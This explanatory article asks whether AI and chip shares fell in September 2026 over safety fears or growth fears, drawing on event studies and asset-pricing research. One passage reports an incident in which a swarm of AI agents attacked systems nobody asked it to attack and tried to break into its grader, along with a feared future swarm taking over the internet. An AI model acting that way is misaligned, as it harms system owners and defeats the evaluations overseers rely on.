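# Why AI shares fell in September 2026: safety fears or growth fears

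## The warnings and the fall in AI shares

On Monday 14 September 2026, shares of companies that supply or finance artificial intelligence fell in Asia, Europe and the United States. Chipmakers' shares fell the most. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks thirty US-listed chip companies, lost 5.86% that day. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI and SpaceX, said the same day that they agreed.

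Two explanations have competed since. The safety explanation is that AI shares fell because the people who run the laboratories had warned of danger and called for a slowdown, meaning a voluntary or government-imposed cut in the pace at which AI models become more capable. The growth explanation is that slowing growth in AI revenue led to the warnings, the fall in shares, or both. The investor Michael Burry argued that the warnings were cover for slowing growth. Why the laboratories warned of danger and why investors sold are separate questions.

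### How the companies depend on one another

AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI need a great deal of computing power to train their models and answer customers' requests. They rent most of it from hyperscalers, which are very large cloud or internet companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and from neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to rent out AI computing. (Meta is also a hyperscaler, but it builds mostly for its own use.) These companies fill their data centres with processors from Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom and memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced processors and relies on machines built by ASML in the Netherlands. Companies such as Corning and Coherent supply optical parts.

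China's Securities Times (证券时报), citing the New York Times, put OpenAI's expected spending on computing at about $750 billion by 2030, up from an earlier OpenAI forecast of about $600 billion (*刚刚，暴跌11%，超级巨头利空突袭，日韩股市大跌*, 2026). According to the same newspaper, Anthropic had signed $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months as demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork grew rapidly.

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure is the money they spend on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, and most of this spending becomes other companies' revenue. Nvidia needs its customers to keep building because it earns its money on new orders, whereas Microsoft or Amazon can stop building and still charge for the data centres they already own. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune's Roytburg for *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026)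 that if AI progress slows, the hyperscalers can "just digest what they have", and their cash flow rises as their capital expenditure falls. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when the company built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. Luria said a slowdown would hurt companies such as Nvidia and CoreWeave far more. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave also have to pay interest on their debt, whether or not their tenants want more space.

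The effect on chipmakers depends on what the laboratories slow down. *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), a market commentary on the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界), distinguished three cases. If laboratories only release models less often, they bring products to market a little later and hardware orders hardly change. If they stop enlarging their training runs, demand for processors and high-speed memory weakens. If the companies cut capital spending on data centres, every supplier in the chain has to lower its forecasts of orders and profits.

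Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet held an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, so nobody could sell their shares on a stock exchange that September. Investors who had changed their minds about the two companies had to trade shares in related companies instead. SoftBank, a Japanese group and major investor in OpenAI, was one of the closest substitutes.

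### The warnings, 8 to 13 September

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Coxon argued that their safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

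A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making models pursue the aims their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed the company was trying its best. In the same period Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in attempts to make biological weapons, to spy on Ukraine and to run dating scams.

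The idea of a slowdown was in the news before Amodei's essay. Bloomberg had reported hours earlier that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), a digest of the New York Times report on the essay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also begun talks about a joint standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information, as relayed by 证券时报.

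In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it makes its models more capable, though progress would still seem fast. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If left unchecked, he wrote, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

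His second reason was a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei granted that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

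The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others. His precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank.
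2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify one.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". None of the three steps he described is a cut in spending on computing power. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that developers would lose no commercial advantage under a coordinated approach.

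Altman answered on X: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, as Gupta reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026). Musk's whole reply is the title of Brewster's *'Dario is right'* (2026). OpenAI would also match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, Constantin wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), while Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate lawfully. None of the three announced a moratorium on training, and Luria told Roytburg that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down".

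In an interview with Fortune that Saturday, Altman also said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, and gave worries about AI safety as one reason. Anthropic reportedly kept to its plan for an autumn listing on Nasdaq, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). On Sunday President Donald Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI, saying he worried about losing the country's edge over China.

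### Monday 14 September

Tokyo and Seoul were among the first markets to open after the weekend. SoftBank fell as much as 13.2% early in the session, according to the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), which cited Reuters in *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026). SoftBank closed down 10.7%, the Associated Press's Choe reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). Traders in Tokyo were reacting both to Altman's support for a slowdown and to the delay to OpenAI's IPO, which put off a large payday for SoftBank. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia fell as much as 9.8%. In Seoul, SK Hynix and Samsung pulled the main index, the Kospi, down 3.3%.

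European technology shares followed. ASML lost 6% and TSMC 1.2%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The article's figure for SoftBank, a 13% fall, matches the day's low rather than the close, so its TSMC figure may also be from mid-session.

Selling was heaviest in chip shares when New York opened. At 9:37 a.m. the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down nearly 6% (Yicai [第一财经], *费城半导体指数大跌近6%*, 2026). Half an hour later the loss had narrowed to about 5% (21st Century Business Herald [21世纪经济报道], *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%*, 2026), but it widened again, and the index closed down 5.86%, its largest one-day fall since 1 July (21st Century Business Herald [21世纪经济报道], *美股半导体股全线大跌，康宁重挫13%*, 2026). All thirty of its members fell, according to JRJ's closing report (金融界, *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮*, 2026), which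 also cited media estimates that the chip supply chain lost more than $500 billion of market value.

The wider market fell much less than AI shares. The Nasdaq Composite closed down 0.6% at 26,186 and the S&P 500, the broad US index, closed down 0.5%, CBS News reported in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. That day, oil traded above $105 a barrel and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%.

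The table lists prices during the session separately from closing prices, because the larger falls quoted are often measured at the day's low. A dash in the last price column means the reporters named beside it gave no closing price.

| Share or index | During the session | Close | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | down 1.3% | down 0.6% | Choe |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | down almost 6% | down 5.86% | 第一财经; 21世纪经济报道 |
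| Nvidia | down over 4% | down 3.4% | 第一财经; CBS News |
| AMD | down over 6% | down over 4% | 第一财经; 金融界 |
| Intel | down over 7% | down over 5% | 第一财经; 金融界 |
| Micron | down over 7% | down 5.3% | 第一财经; CBS News |
| Arm | down over 7% | down 9.7% | 21世纪经济报道; 金融界 |
| Corning | down over 9% | down 13.7% | 21世纪经济报道; 金融界 |
| Coherent | down over 8% | down 12.7% | 21世纪经济报道; 金融界 |
| Microsoft | up 1.6% | up nearly 2% | Roytburg; 21世纪经济报道 |
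| Meta | up 1.4% | up over 2.7% | Roytburg; 21世纪经济报道 |
| Alphabet | up almost 2% | – | Roytburg |
| Amazon | down 1.6% | down over 1% | Roytburg; 21世纪经济报道 |
| Oracle | down 6.1% | – | 21世纪经济报道 |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | down 13.2% | down 10.7% | 凤凰网; Choe |
| SK Hynix (Seoul) | down 5.3% | – | 凤凰网 |
| SK Hynix (New York) | down over 6% | down 7.6% | 21世纪经济报道; 金融界 |
| Samsung (Seoul) | down 3.7% | – | 凤凰网 |
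| TSMC | down 1.2% (time not stated) | – | The News International |

The Nasdaq won back more than half of its early loss, and the chip index ended almost where it had been ten minutes after the opening. Among chip and hardware shares, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Micron recovered part of their morning losses, while Arm and the optical suppliers kept falling until the close. Microsoft and Meta added to their gains. Alphabet very probably kept its gains, because it and Meta dominate the communication services sector of the S&P 500, which rose 2.79% while the technology sector lost 1.67%, according to Xinhua. Oracle, which also rents out computing power, had separate news that day, a new round of layoffs. Roytburg said the neoclouds "came under pressure" in the morning but gave no prices.

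Some shares rose sharply. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta gained between 12% and 14%, according to the Austrian news agency APA's closing report, *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). A fund that tracks the cybersecurity industry rose 10.66%, its best day ever. Among software companies that had fallen sharply earlier on fears of competition from AI, Autodesk rose 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3%.

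Trump returned to the subject the same day, writing on social media, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and ..." and adding that only China was happy about it. In another post, he said the one guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He later told an AI conference, "It's a hoax," according to the New York Times as quoted by The News International, and said robots were not going to take over the world.

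### After the fall

Chip shares rebounded within the week. On Thursday 17 September, the day after the Federal Reserve's meeting ended, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rose 3.14% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.69%, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻, *美股收盘*, 2026). Arm gained more than 8%, Intel more than 7% and AMD more than 6%. The semiconductor index had to rise about 6.2% from Monday's close to return to where it had started, and Thursday's gain was about half of that.

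By Friday 9 October, less than four weeks after the fall, the index stood about 6% above its level before Amodei's essay, by a rough calculation. It lost 692.72 points, or 5.86%, on 14 September, which implies a drop from about 11,820 to about 11,130. On Monday 19 October it closed at 11,316 after a gain of 1.61%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026). Reversing that gain and the previous week's loss of more than 11% puts the index at 12,500 or higher on 9 October.

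The index's level on 30 September is less certain. *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026), published by 24/7 Wall St., includes a trader's post saying the index was at its lowest in nearly a month on the morning of 15 October. If the post is right, the index was higher than that in the last days of September, and almost certainly above its 14 September close. These figures don't show whether it had already passed 11,820 by the end of the month. The recovery was short. By Friday 16 October the index had fallen for eight sessions in a row, to about 11,140, within a few points of its 14 September close.

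## How a cause can be assigned to a fall in share prices

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors pay for the profits they expect, and they discount them, because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. In simplified form:

P = E(D₁)/(1+r) + E(D₂)/(1+r)² + E(D₃)/(1+r)³ + …

Here P is the share price, E(D₁) is the payout that investors expect after one year, E(D₂) is the payout they expect after two, and r is the discount rate, which rises with interest rates and with the risk investors see in the company. If prices work this way, only news that changes expected profits or the discount rate should move them, so bad news that everybody expected should have no effect.

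Both explanations of the September fall depend mainly on lower expected profits. Investors may have expected AI laboratories to order fewer chips, either because the laboratories would choose to slow down or because they would earn too little to pay for the chips. Either belief lowers the price of a chipmaker's shares, so we cannot tell from the fall alone which one investors held.

### Event studies and abnormal returns

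Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share with an event study, a method that MacKinlay (1997) reviewed in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The researcher picks the day or days on which the news could have affected the price, estimates how the share would have moved without the news, and subtracts that estimate from what happened. The difference is the abnormal return:

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − E(Rᵢₜ | Xₜ)

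Rᵢₜ is the actual return on share i on day t, and E(Rᵢₜ | Xₜ) is the return predicted from other information, Xₜ. Usually Xₜ is the return on the whole market that day, Rₘₜ, and the predicted return is α + βRₘₜ. The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event, so that the event itself can't distort the estimates.

As an illustration, suppose that Nvidia usually moves 1.8 times as much as the market and that α is zero. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 14 September, which predicts a fall of 0.9% for Nvidia. Nvidia fell 3.4%, so 2.5% is left to explain. (The 1.8 is an assumption chosen for the example.)

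Whether 2.5% is a large gap depends on how much the share moves on ordinary days. MacKinlay used a standard deviation of 2% for one-day abnormal returns in his calculations. By that measure, Nvidia's gap is 1.25 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large, up or down, would occur on about one ordinary day in five. A single share on a single day is weak evidence. With the same standard deviation, a conventional statistical test would detect a true abnormal return of 2% only 17% of the time with one case, and 99% of the time with twenty.

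The method therefore works best on events that happen repeatedly. MacKinlay demonstrated it on 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. When earnings beat forecasts by more than 2.5%, the shares gained an abnormal 0.97% on average that day, and when earnings missed by more than 2.5%, they lost an abnormal 0.68%. Chance alone was very unlikely to produce either result. The September warnings happened only once, and the thirty chip shares that fell on 14 September don't amount to thirty separate tests, because such shares tend to rise and fall together.

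### Other news, leaks and the choice of comparison

An abnormal return measures the combined effect of everything unusual that affected a share during the chosen period. New York does not trade at weekends, so Monday's opening prices reflected Amodei's essay, Altman's remark that OpenAI would probably put off its IPO, and the falls in Tokyo and Seoul all at once. Oil prices and bond yields were also high that day. The IPO delay is especially hard to classify because Altman gave safety as one reason for it, but a sceptic could take it as a sign of disappointing sales.

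Investors may also have learned part of the news early. In MacKinlay's earnings example, the shares of companies with good news had already earned an abnormal return of 1.0% over the twenty trading days before the announcement, slightly more than on the day itself. Coxon and Hubinger had given their warnings by Wednesday 9 September, so investors had time to react before the weekend. An event study that begins on Monday would miss any reaction in those days.

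When investors partly expect news, the price move on the day also understates its full effect. Suppose a slowdown would cut the value of a chipmaker's share from $100 to $90, and investors already think it 60% likely. The share trades at $94. When the slowdown becomes certain, the price drops to $90, a fall of 4.3%, although the slowdown has cost shareholders 10%. MacKinlay noted that researchers have the same problem with new regulation, because politicians debate it for months and prices adjust gradually as it becomes more likely. A slowdown that depends on an antitrust waiver, foreign governments and talks between companies is much more like new regulation than an earnings announcement.

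The size of the abnormal fall also depends on what Nvidia is compared with. If we assume that Nvidia's return on a normal day is about zero, the whole 3.4% fall is abnormal. Measured against the S&P 500, as above, the abnormal fall is 2.5%. Measured one for one against the chip index, which lost 5.86%, Nvidia did about 2.5 percentage points *better* than expected. Comparing Nvidia with other chipmakers is a reasonable way to find out what was special about Nvidia, but it subtracts the shock to the whole industry, which is what is in dispute here. The S&P 500 is also an imperfect benchmark, because it contains Nvidia and other AI companies. If the warnings dragged the index down, subtracting its fall removes some of their effect.

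A more promising approach is to look at which shares moved, since two explanations for a price change may imply moves in different shares. MacKinlay gives an example from the study of mergers. In 1965 the legal scholar Henry Manne pointed out that if mergers are profitable because they reduce competition, shares in both the buyer and the target should rise, whereas if the buyer is just paying for control, only the target's should. Later researchers found that in 663 successful takeovers between 1960 and 1985, the targets' shareholders gained more than 20% on average and the buyers' about 1%, which fits the second explanation much better.

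### Large moves and the news beside them

Event studies start with news and look for a price move. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988) does this and also works in the other direction, from price moves to news. It first examines 49 major political, military and policy events between 1941 and 1987, from Pearl Harbor to the nomination of Alan Greenspan to head the Federal Reserve. It includes only events that were the lead story in the New York Times and that the newspaper's business pages said had affected the market, which should have exaggerated the effect of news. The S&P index moved 1.46% on average on those days, up or down, against 0.56% on all days, a real but modest difference for events that included wars, assassinations and elections.

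They then listed the fifty largest one-day moves since 1946 with the New York Times's explanation for each. Some had an obvious cause, such as the 6.62% fall on the first trading day after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but many did not. When the index lost 6.73% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". Economic news, such as surprises in industrial production, inflation and interest rates, explained about a fifth of the monthly variation in share returns in one version of their analysis and at most about a third in others. Cutler and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to explain even half of the variation in prices with public news about profits and discount rates.

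Other economists have found that news explains more of the movement in share prices. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, used software to sort news by type and tone. They found a considerably stronger link between news and prices once they had separated relevant stories from the rest. Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee (2015), in *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices*, concluded that news about fundamentals largely drives prices, by changing forecasts of dividends and interest rates. So a large fall may have no cause, but it isn't safe to assume that.

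Most people learned why AI shares fell from the next day's reports, and there is good research on how far to trust such reports. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) covers 8,049 large daily moves in 19 national markets, including every US move of at least 2.5% since 1900. Trained reviewers read the newspaper articles published before the market reopened and assigned each move to one of 17 categories, including "unknown". In the United States, newspapers attributed over 36% of the moves to government policy, including central banking and war, and 24% to economic news. They had no explanation for 17%, though that share has fallen from about 35% to 10% over the past ninety years.

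The newspapers often disagreed. For US moves since 1980, two people reading the Wall Street Journal on the same move chose the same category 78% of the time. Across all the newspapers, agreement dropped to 58%, compared with 19% expected by chance. When the US market rose 5% on 26 December 2018, the Wall Street Journal wrote that traders were "scratching their heads", the New York Times credited strong holiday shopping, and the Los Angeles Times offered three explanations, including a planned US delegation to China.

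Still, the attributions passed several checks. The moves that newspapers attributed to central banks were clustered around the Federal Reserve's meetings. When the reported cause implied that bank shares should react more strongly than the market, they did. Baker and colleagues also found that moves with a clear cause tended to be abrupt, with much of the day's movement in a single fifteen-minute interval. The fall of 14 September seems to fit this pattern. The chip index was down about as much seven minutes after the opening as at the close, which strongly suggests that investors were reacting to something they had learned before trading began, though the timing doesn't show which piece of weekend news it was.

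These two studies are about whole markets, so applying them to September requires care. The S&P 500's fall on 14 September was slightly smaller than its average daily move in the 1941–1987 data and well below the 2.5% threshold. The event to explain is a sharp shift within the market, from some shares into others.

### Asking the investors

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, asked investors directly about the crash of Monday 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. For *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (1987), he posted 3,250 questionnaires within the week and received 991 completed ones. The main surveys asked investors to rate ten news items from 1 to 7 by how much each had mattered to them that day.

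The fall in prices that same morning got the highest rating, 5.1 from individual investors and 5.9 from institutions. A US attack on an Iranian oil station, the best candidate for real news that Monday, got only 3.7 and 3.3. Buyers and sellers rated the news items similarly, so these ratings hardly explain who sold. About two thirds of respondents said their own theory of the crash was about investor psychology, and the rest chose fundamentals such as profits or interest rates. Shiller inferred that investors had largely driven the fall themselves by reacting to falling prices and to each other.

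One of Shiller's survey results fits badly with the idea that investors were reacting to falling prices. Only 18% of individuals and 34% of institutions said they would have judged the market or traded very differently if they had heard all the same news except the price falls. Shiller thought the question might have been too subtle. His sample also left out foreign investors and gave small and large investors' answers equal weight. But falling prices mattered abroad too. When Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui surveyed Japanese institutions for *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash: The Case of Japan*, respondents were thinking mainly about the drop in US share prices.

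The falls in September 2026 began in Asia, and some American sellers may have been reacting to those falls more than to anything Amodei or Altman had said. In that case, the warnings could have started the selling without causing all of it.

### Why the laboratories warned and why investors sold

The heads of the laboratories might have spoken out because they feared the danger, or because they wanted cover for slowing growth. Investors might have sold because the warnings made them expect a slowdown, or because they doubted AI revenue. Neither answer settles the other, and all four combinations are possible:

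- The laboratory heads were afraid, and investors sold because they expected a slowdown. This is the safety explanation in full.
- The laboratory heads were afraid, but investors sold because they doubted the revenue. An investor could have ignored Amodei's essay and still been alarmed by the delay to OpenAI's IPO.
- The laboratory heads wanted cover, and investors believed them and sold because they expected a slowdown.
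- The laboratory heads wanted cover, and investors saw through it and sold because growth was weakening. This is the growth explanation in full.

Investors believe the same thing in the first and third cases, and prices move the same way, so share prices can't show whether Amodei and Altman were sincere. Judging that requires other evidence, such as what they knew about their companies' revenue and what they had said about danger while revenue was growing fast. Real cases may also be mixed, since a chief executive can have two motives and the thousands of investors who sold certainly had more than one among them.

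Revenue figures published after September need similar care. The laboratories knew their sales at the time, but most investors did not. Weak sales reported in October could show that a laboratory had something to cover up, but they could not have caused selling on 14 September unless investors already suspected them.

The table shows what to expect under each explanation of the selling. Chipmakers should fall in both cases, so their losses do little to distinguish between the two. Hyperscalers' shares are more useful, because these companies can save money if AI progress slows, as Luria argued, but would suffer if the laboratories could not pay for the computing capacity they rent. The test is imperfect, because hyperscalers could respond to weak demand by building less, which would limit their losses.

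| | Safety explanation | Growth explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Shares fall when trading resumes after the warnings, and again whenever a slowdown becomes more likely | Shares fall on news of weak revenue or lower spending plans, including in weeks without any warnings |
| Which shares fall | Chipmakers, optical suppliers and neoclouds fall most; hyperscalers hold steady or rise | Chipmakers and neoclouds fall, and so do hyperscalers that depend on the laboratories' rent |
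| How long the fall lasts | Shares recover if nobody slows down or if orders for chips hold up; they stay low if a real slowdown follows | Shares stay low until revenue figures reassure investors, and fall further if the figures are poor |
| What later accounts show | Revenue was still growing fast in September, or investors had no sign that it wasn't | Revenue growth had slowed before the warnings, and investors had some sign of it by 14 September |

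## The safety reading: fear of extinction and fear of a slowdown

The safety explanation contains two different fears. Investors may have sold because they had come to think AI might kill everyone, or because they expected laboratories to develop AI more slowly and so need fewer chips. Press reports often mixed the two. The headline of Roytburg's Fortune article refers to an "AI doomsday trade", but the article is about data-centre spending, and neither analyst in it mentions extinction. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) mentions "dire pronouncements" about danger to humanity, but the four investors it quotes discuss orders, regulation, interest rates and share valuations. According to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report, investors worried that an industry-wide slowdown would have knock-on effects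 for AI companies and limit the spread of AI.

Fear of a slowdown should hurt Nvidia's shares more than Microsoft's, because Nvidia would lose orders if the AI laboratories slowed down, while Microsoft might save money. Fear of extinction should affect both alike, since shareholders in either company would lose just as much if everyone died.

### What a risk of extinction would do to share prices

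The pricing formula in the previous section becomes much shorter if a company's payout grows at the same rate g every year for ever:

P = D/(r−g)

D is next year's payout and r is the discount rate. If a company will pay $3 a share next year, r is 8% and g is 5%, the share is worth $3/0.03, or $100.

Now suppose that every year carries an added chance h of human extinction, after which nobody collects anything. Shareholders receive the payout due in t years only if humanity survives that long, which has a probability of (1−h)ᵗ. Multiplying each payout by this probability has nearly the same effect as adding h to the discount rate:

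P ≈ D/(r−g+h)

If h is 0.1% a year, which is about 1% per decade, the share is worth $3/0.031, or $96.77. It has lost 3.2%.

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years works out at a little over 1% a year. The $100 share would fall to about $74 if that risk lasted forever, or to about $91 if it ended after ten years. Investors who had just accepted Hubinger's estimate should therefore have sharply marked down almost every company in the world.

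On 14 September the S&P 500 fell 0.5%. If fear of extinction caused the whole fall, the formula gives an added risk of about 0.015% a year, or roughly one chance in 660 per decade. The same calculation for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which fell 5.86%, gives 0.19% a year, about twelve times as much. But the risk of human extinction is the same whichever shares an investor holds, so fear of it can't explain both falls in full.

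Some shares react more strongly than others to the same risk. When most of a company's profits lie far in the future, r−g is small, so the same h lowers the share price more. An added risk of 0.1% a year lowers the price by 4.8% if r−g is 2%, but by only 2% if r−g is 5%. Fear of extinction could therefore hit fast-growing chipmakers harder than a supermarket chain. But for this to explain the whole gap between the two indices, r−g would have to be about twelve times larger for the S&P 500 than for chipmakers, which isn't plausible. Much of Microsoft's and Meta's value also comes from distant profits, yet their shares rose, as did those of most companies in the S&P 500.

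Fear of extinction may still have risen slightly. Hyperscalers' shares might have lost a fraction of a percent to it and gained more from the prospect of lower spending. Some investors may also have accepted a risk of extinction long before September, in which case share prices already reflected it. But a rise in that fear can't have been the main reason chip shares fell by almost 6% on a day when most other shares rose.

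### Extinction, growth and interest rates

An investor who fears extinction gains nothing by moving money from shares into bonds or cash, because all three are worthless if everybody dies. The only reason to sell is to spend the money sooner. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish worked out what this implies for interest rates, first in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

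They start from a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

In this equation, r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of people's consumption, ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so lenders can demand higher rates. In one example, ρ is 1% and σ is 1, so growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%.

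A risk of extinction raises ρ, because people who may not be alive next year have a reason to spend this year. An added extinction risk of 1% a year raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point. The prospect of either very good or very bad outcomes from AI therefore pushes rates up. Investors who fear a war or a depression buy government bonds, which usually keep paying through such disasters, and yields fall. Extinction would make both shares and bonds worthless, so fear of it should lower the prices of both.

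Chow and colleagues argue that share prices are a much worse guide than interest rates to what investors expect from AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise both profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If payouts grow as fast as consumption, r−g equals ρ + g(1/σ − 1) under the Ramsey rule. Growth then has no effect on share prices when σ is 1, and faster growth lowers them when σ is below 1. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1. Governments might also seize the profits of a transformative AI company, or the company that succeeds might not be publicly listed.

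Chow and colleagues used long-run forecasts for 89 countries as evidence that growth and interest rates move together. When forecasters raised their expectations of growth by one percentage point, real interest rates typically rose by about half a point. The link was consistent, but changes in expected growth never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in rates. They relied on earlier studies of individuals for the effect of mortality. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

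Chow and colleagues concluded in the forum post that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong, because real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Halperin repeated the argument in a March 2026 podcast episode, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By then the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years, but he thought monetary policy was the likely reason and said the rate was within historical norms.

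One reply, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), was that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Growth may bring new products as well as more of the old ones. If people keep finding new things to buy, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become, so they still have a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might then not rise with growth, though they would still rise with the risk of extinction. People may also not respond to that risk as the theory assumes, because someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely still has to pay for retirement if it doesn't happen.

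Evidence from actual AI news fits the theory less well. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw each release as a step towards explosive growth or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. A result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but the result over 30 days on either side was inconclusive.

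They then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner than before. Yields barely changed around the other 13, after which forecasters expected it later.

In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Other economists have proposed different reasons. AI may shift income towards rich households, which save more, or it may hurt the people who buy safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explores the possibility that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews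 and Farboodi doubt this, because the price of insurance against a US default did not move to match. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around those of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

None of these explanations involves investors becoming more afraid of extinction when a better model appears. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 also showed little lasting movement around the releases, whether forecasters saw them as good or bad news for AI progress. This counts somewhat against the slowdown claim too, since one might expect a disappointing model to hurt Nvidia. But a disappointing model is much weaker evidence about future chip orders than a joint call for restraint from the people who place those orders.

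The ten-year bond yield touched 5% on 14 September while shares fell. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would predict this combination after an extinction scare, but it is weak evidence that one occurred. The extra risk implied by the S&P 500's fall, 0.015% a year, would raise yields by only about 0.015 percentage points, and investors also had more ordinary reasons to expect higher rates, such as oil prices and inflation.

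### The case for fear of a slowdown

The second claim has four premises:

1. The warnings told investors something they did not already know.
2. What they learned made a slowdown in AI development more likely.
3. A slowdown would cut capital expenditure on data centres.
4. Lower capital expenditure would cost chipmakers sales, while hyperscalers would keep the cash.

Some objections to these premises are reasons to think a slowdown was unlikely or would have done little harm. If these objections are right, investors may have been wrong to sell, but they could still have sold because they feared a slowdown.

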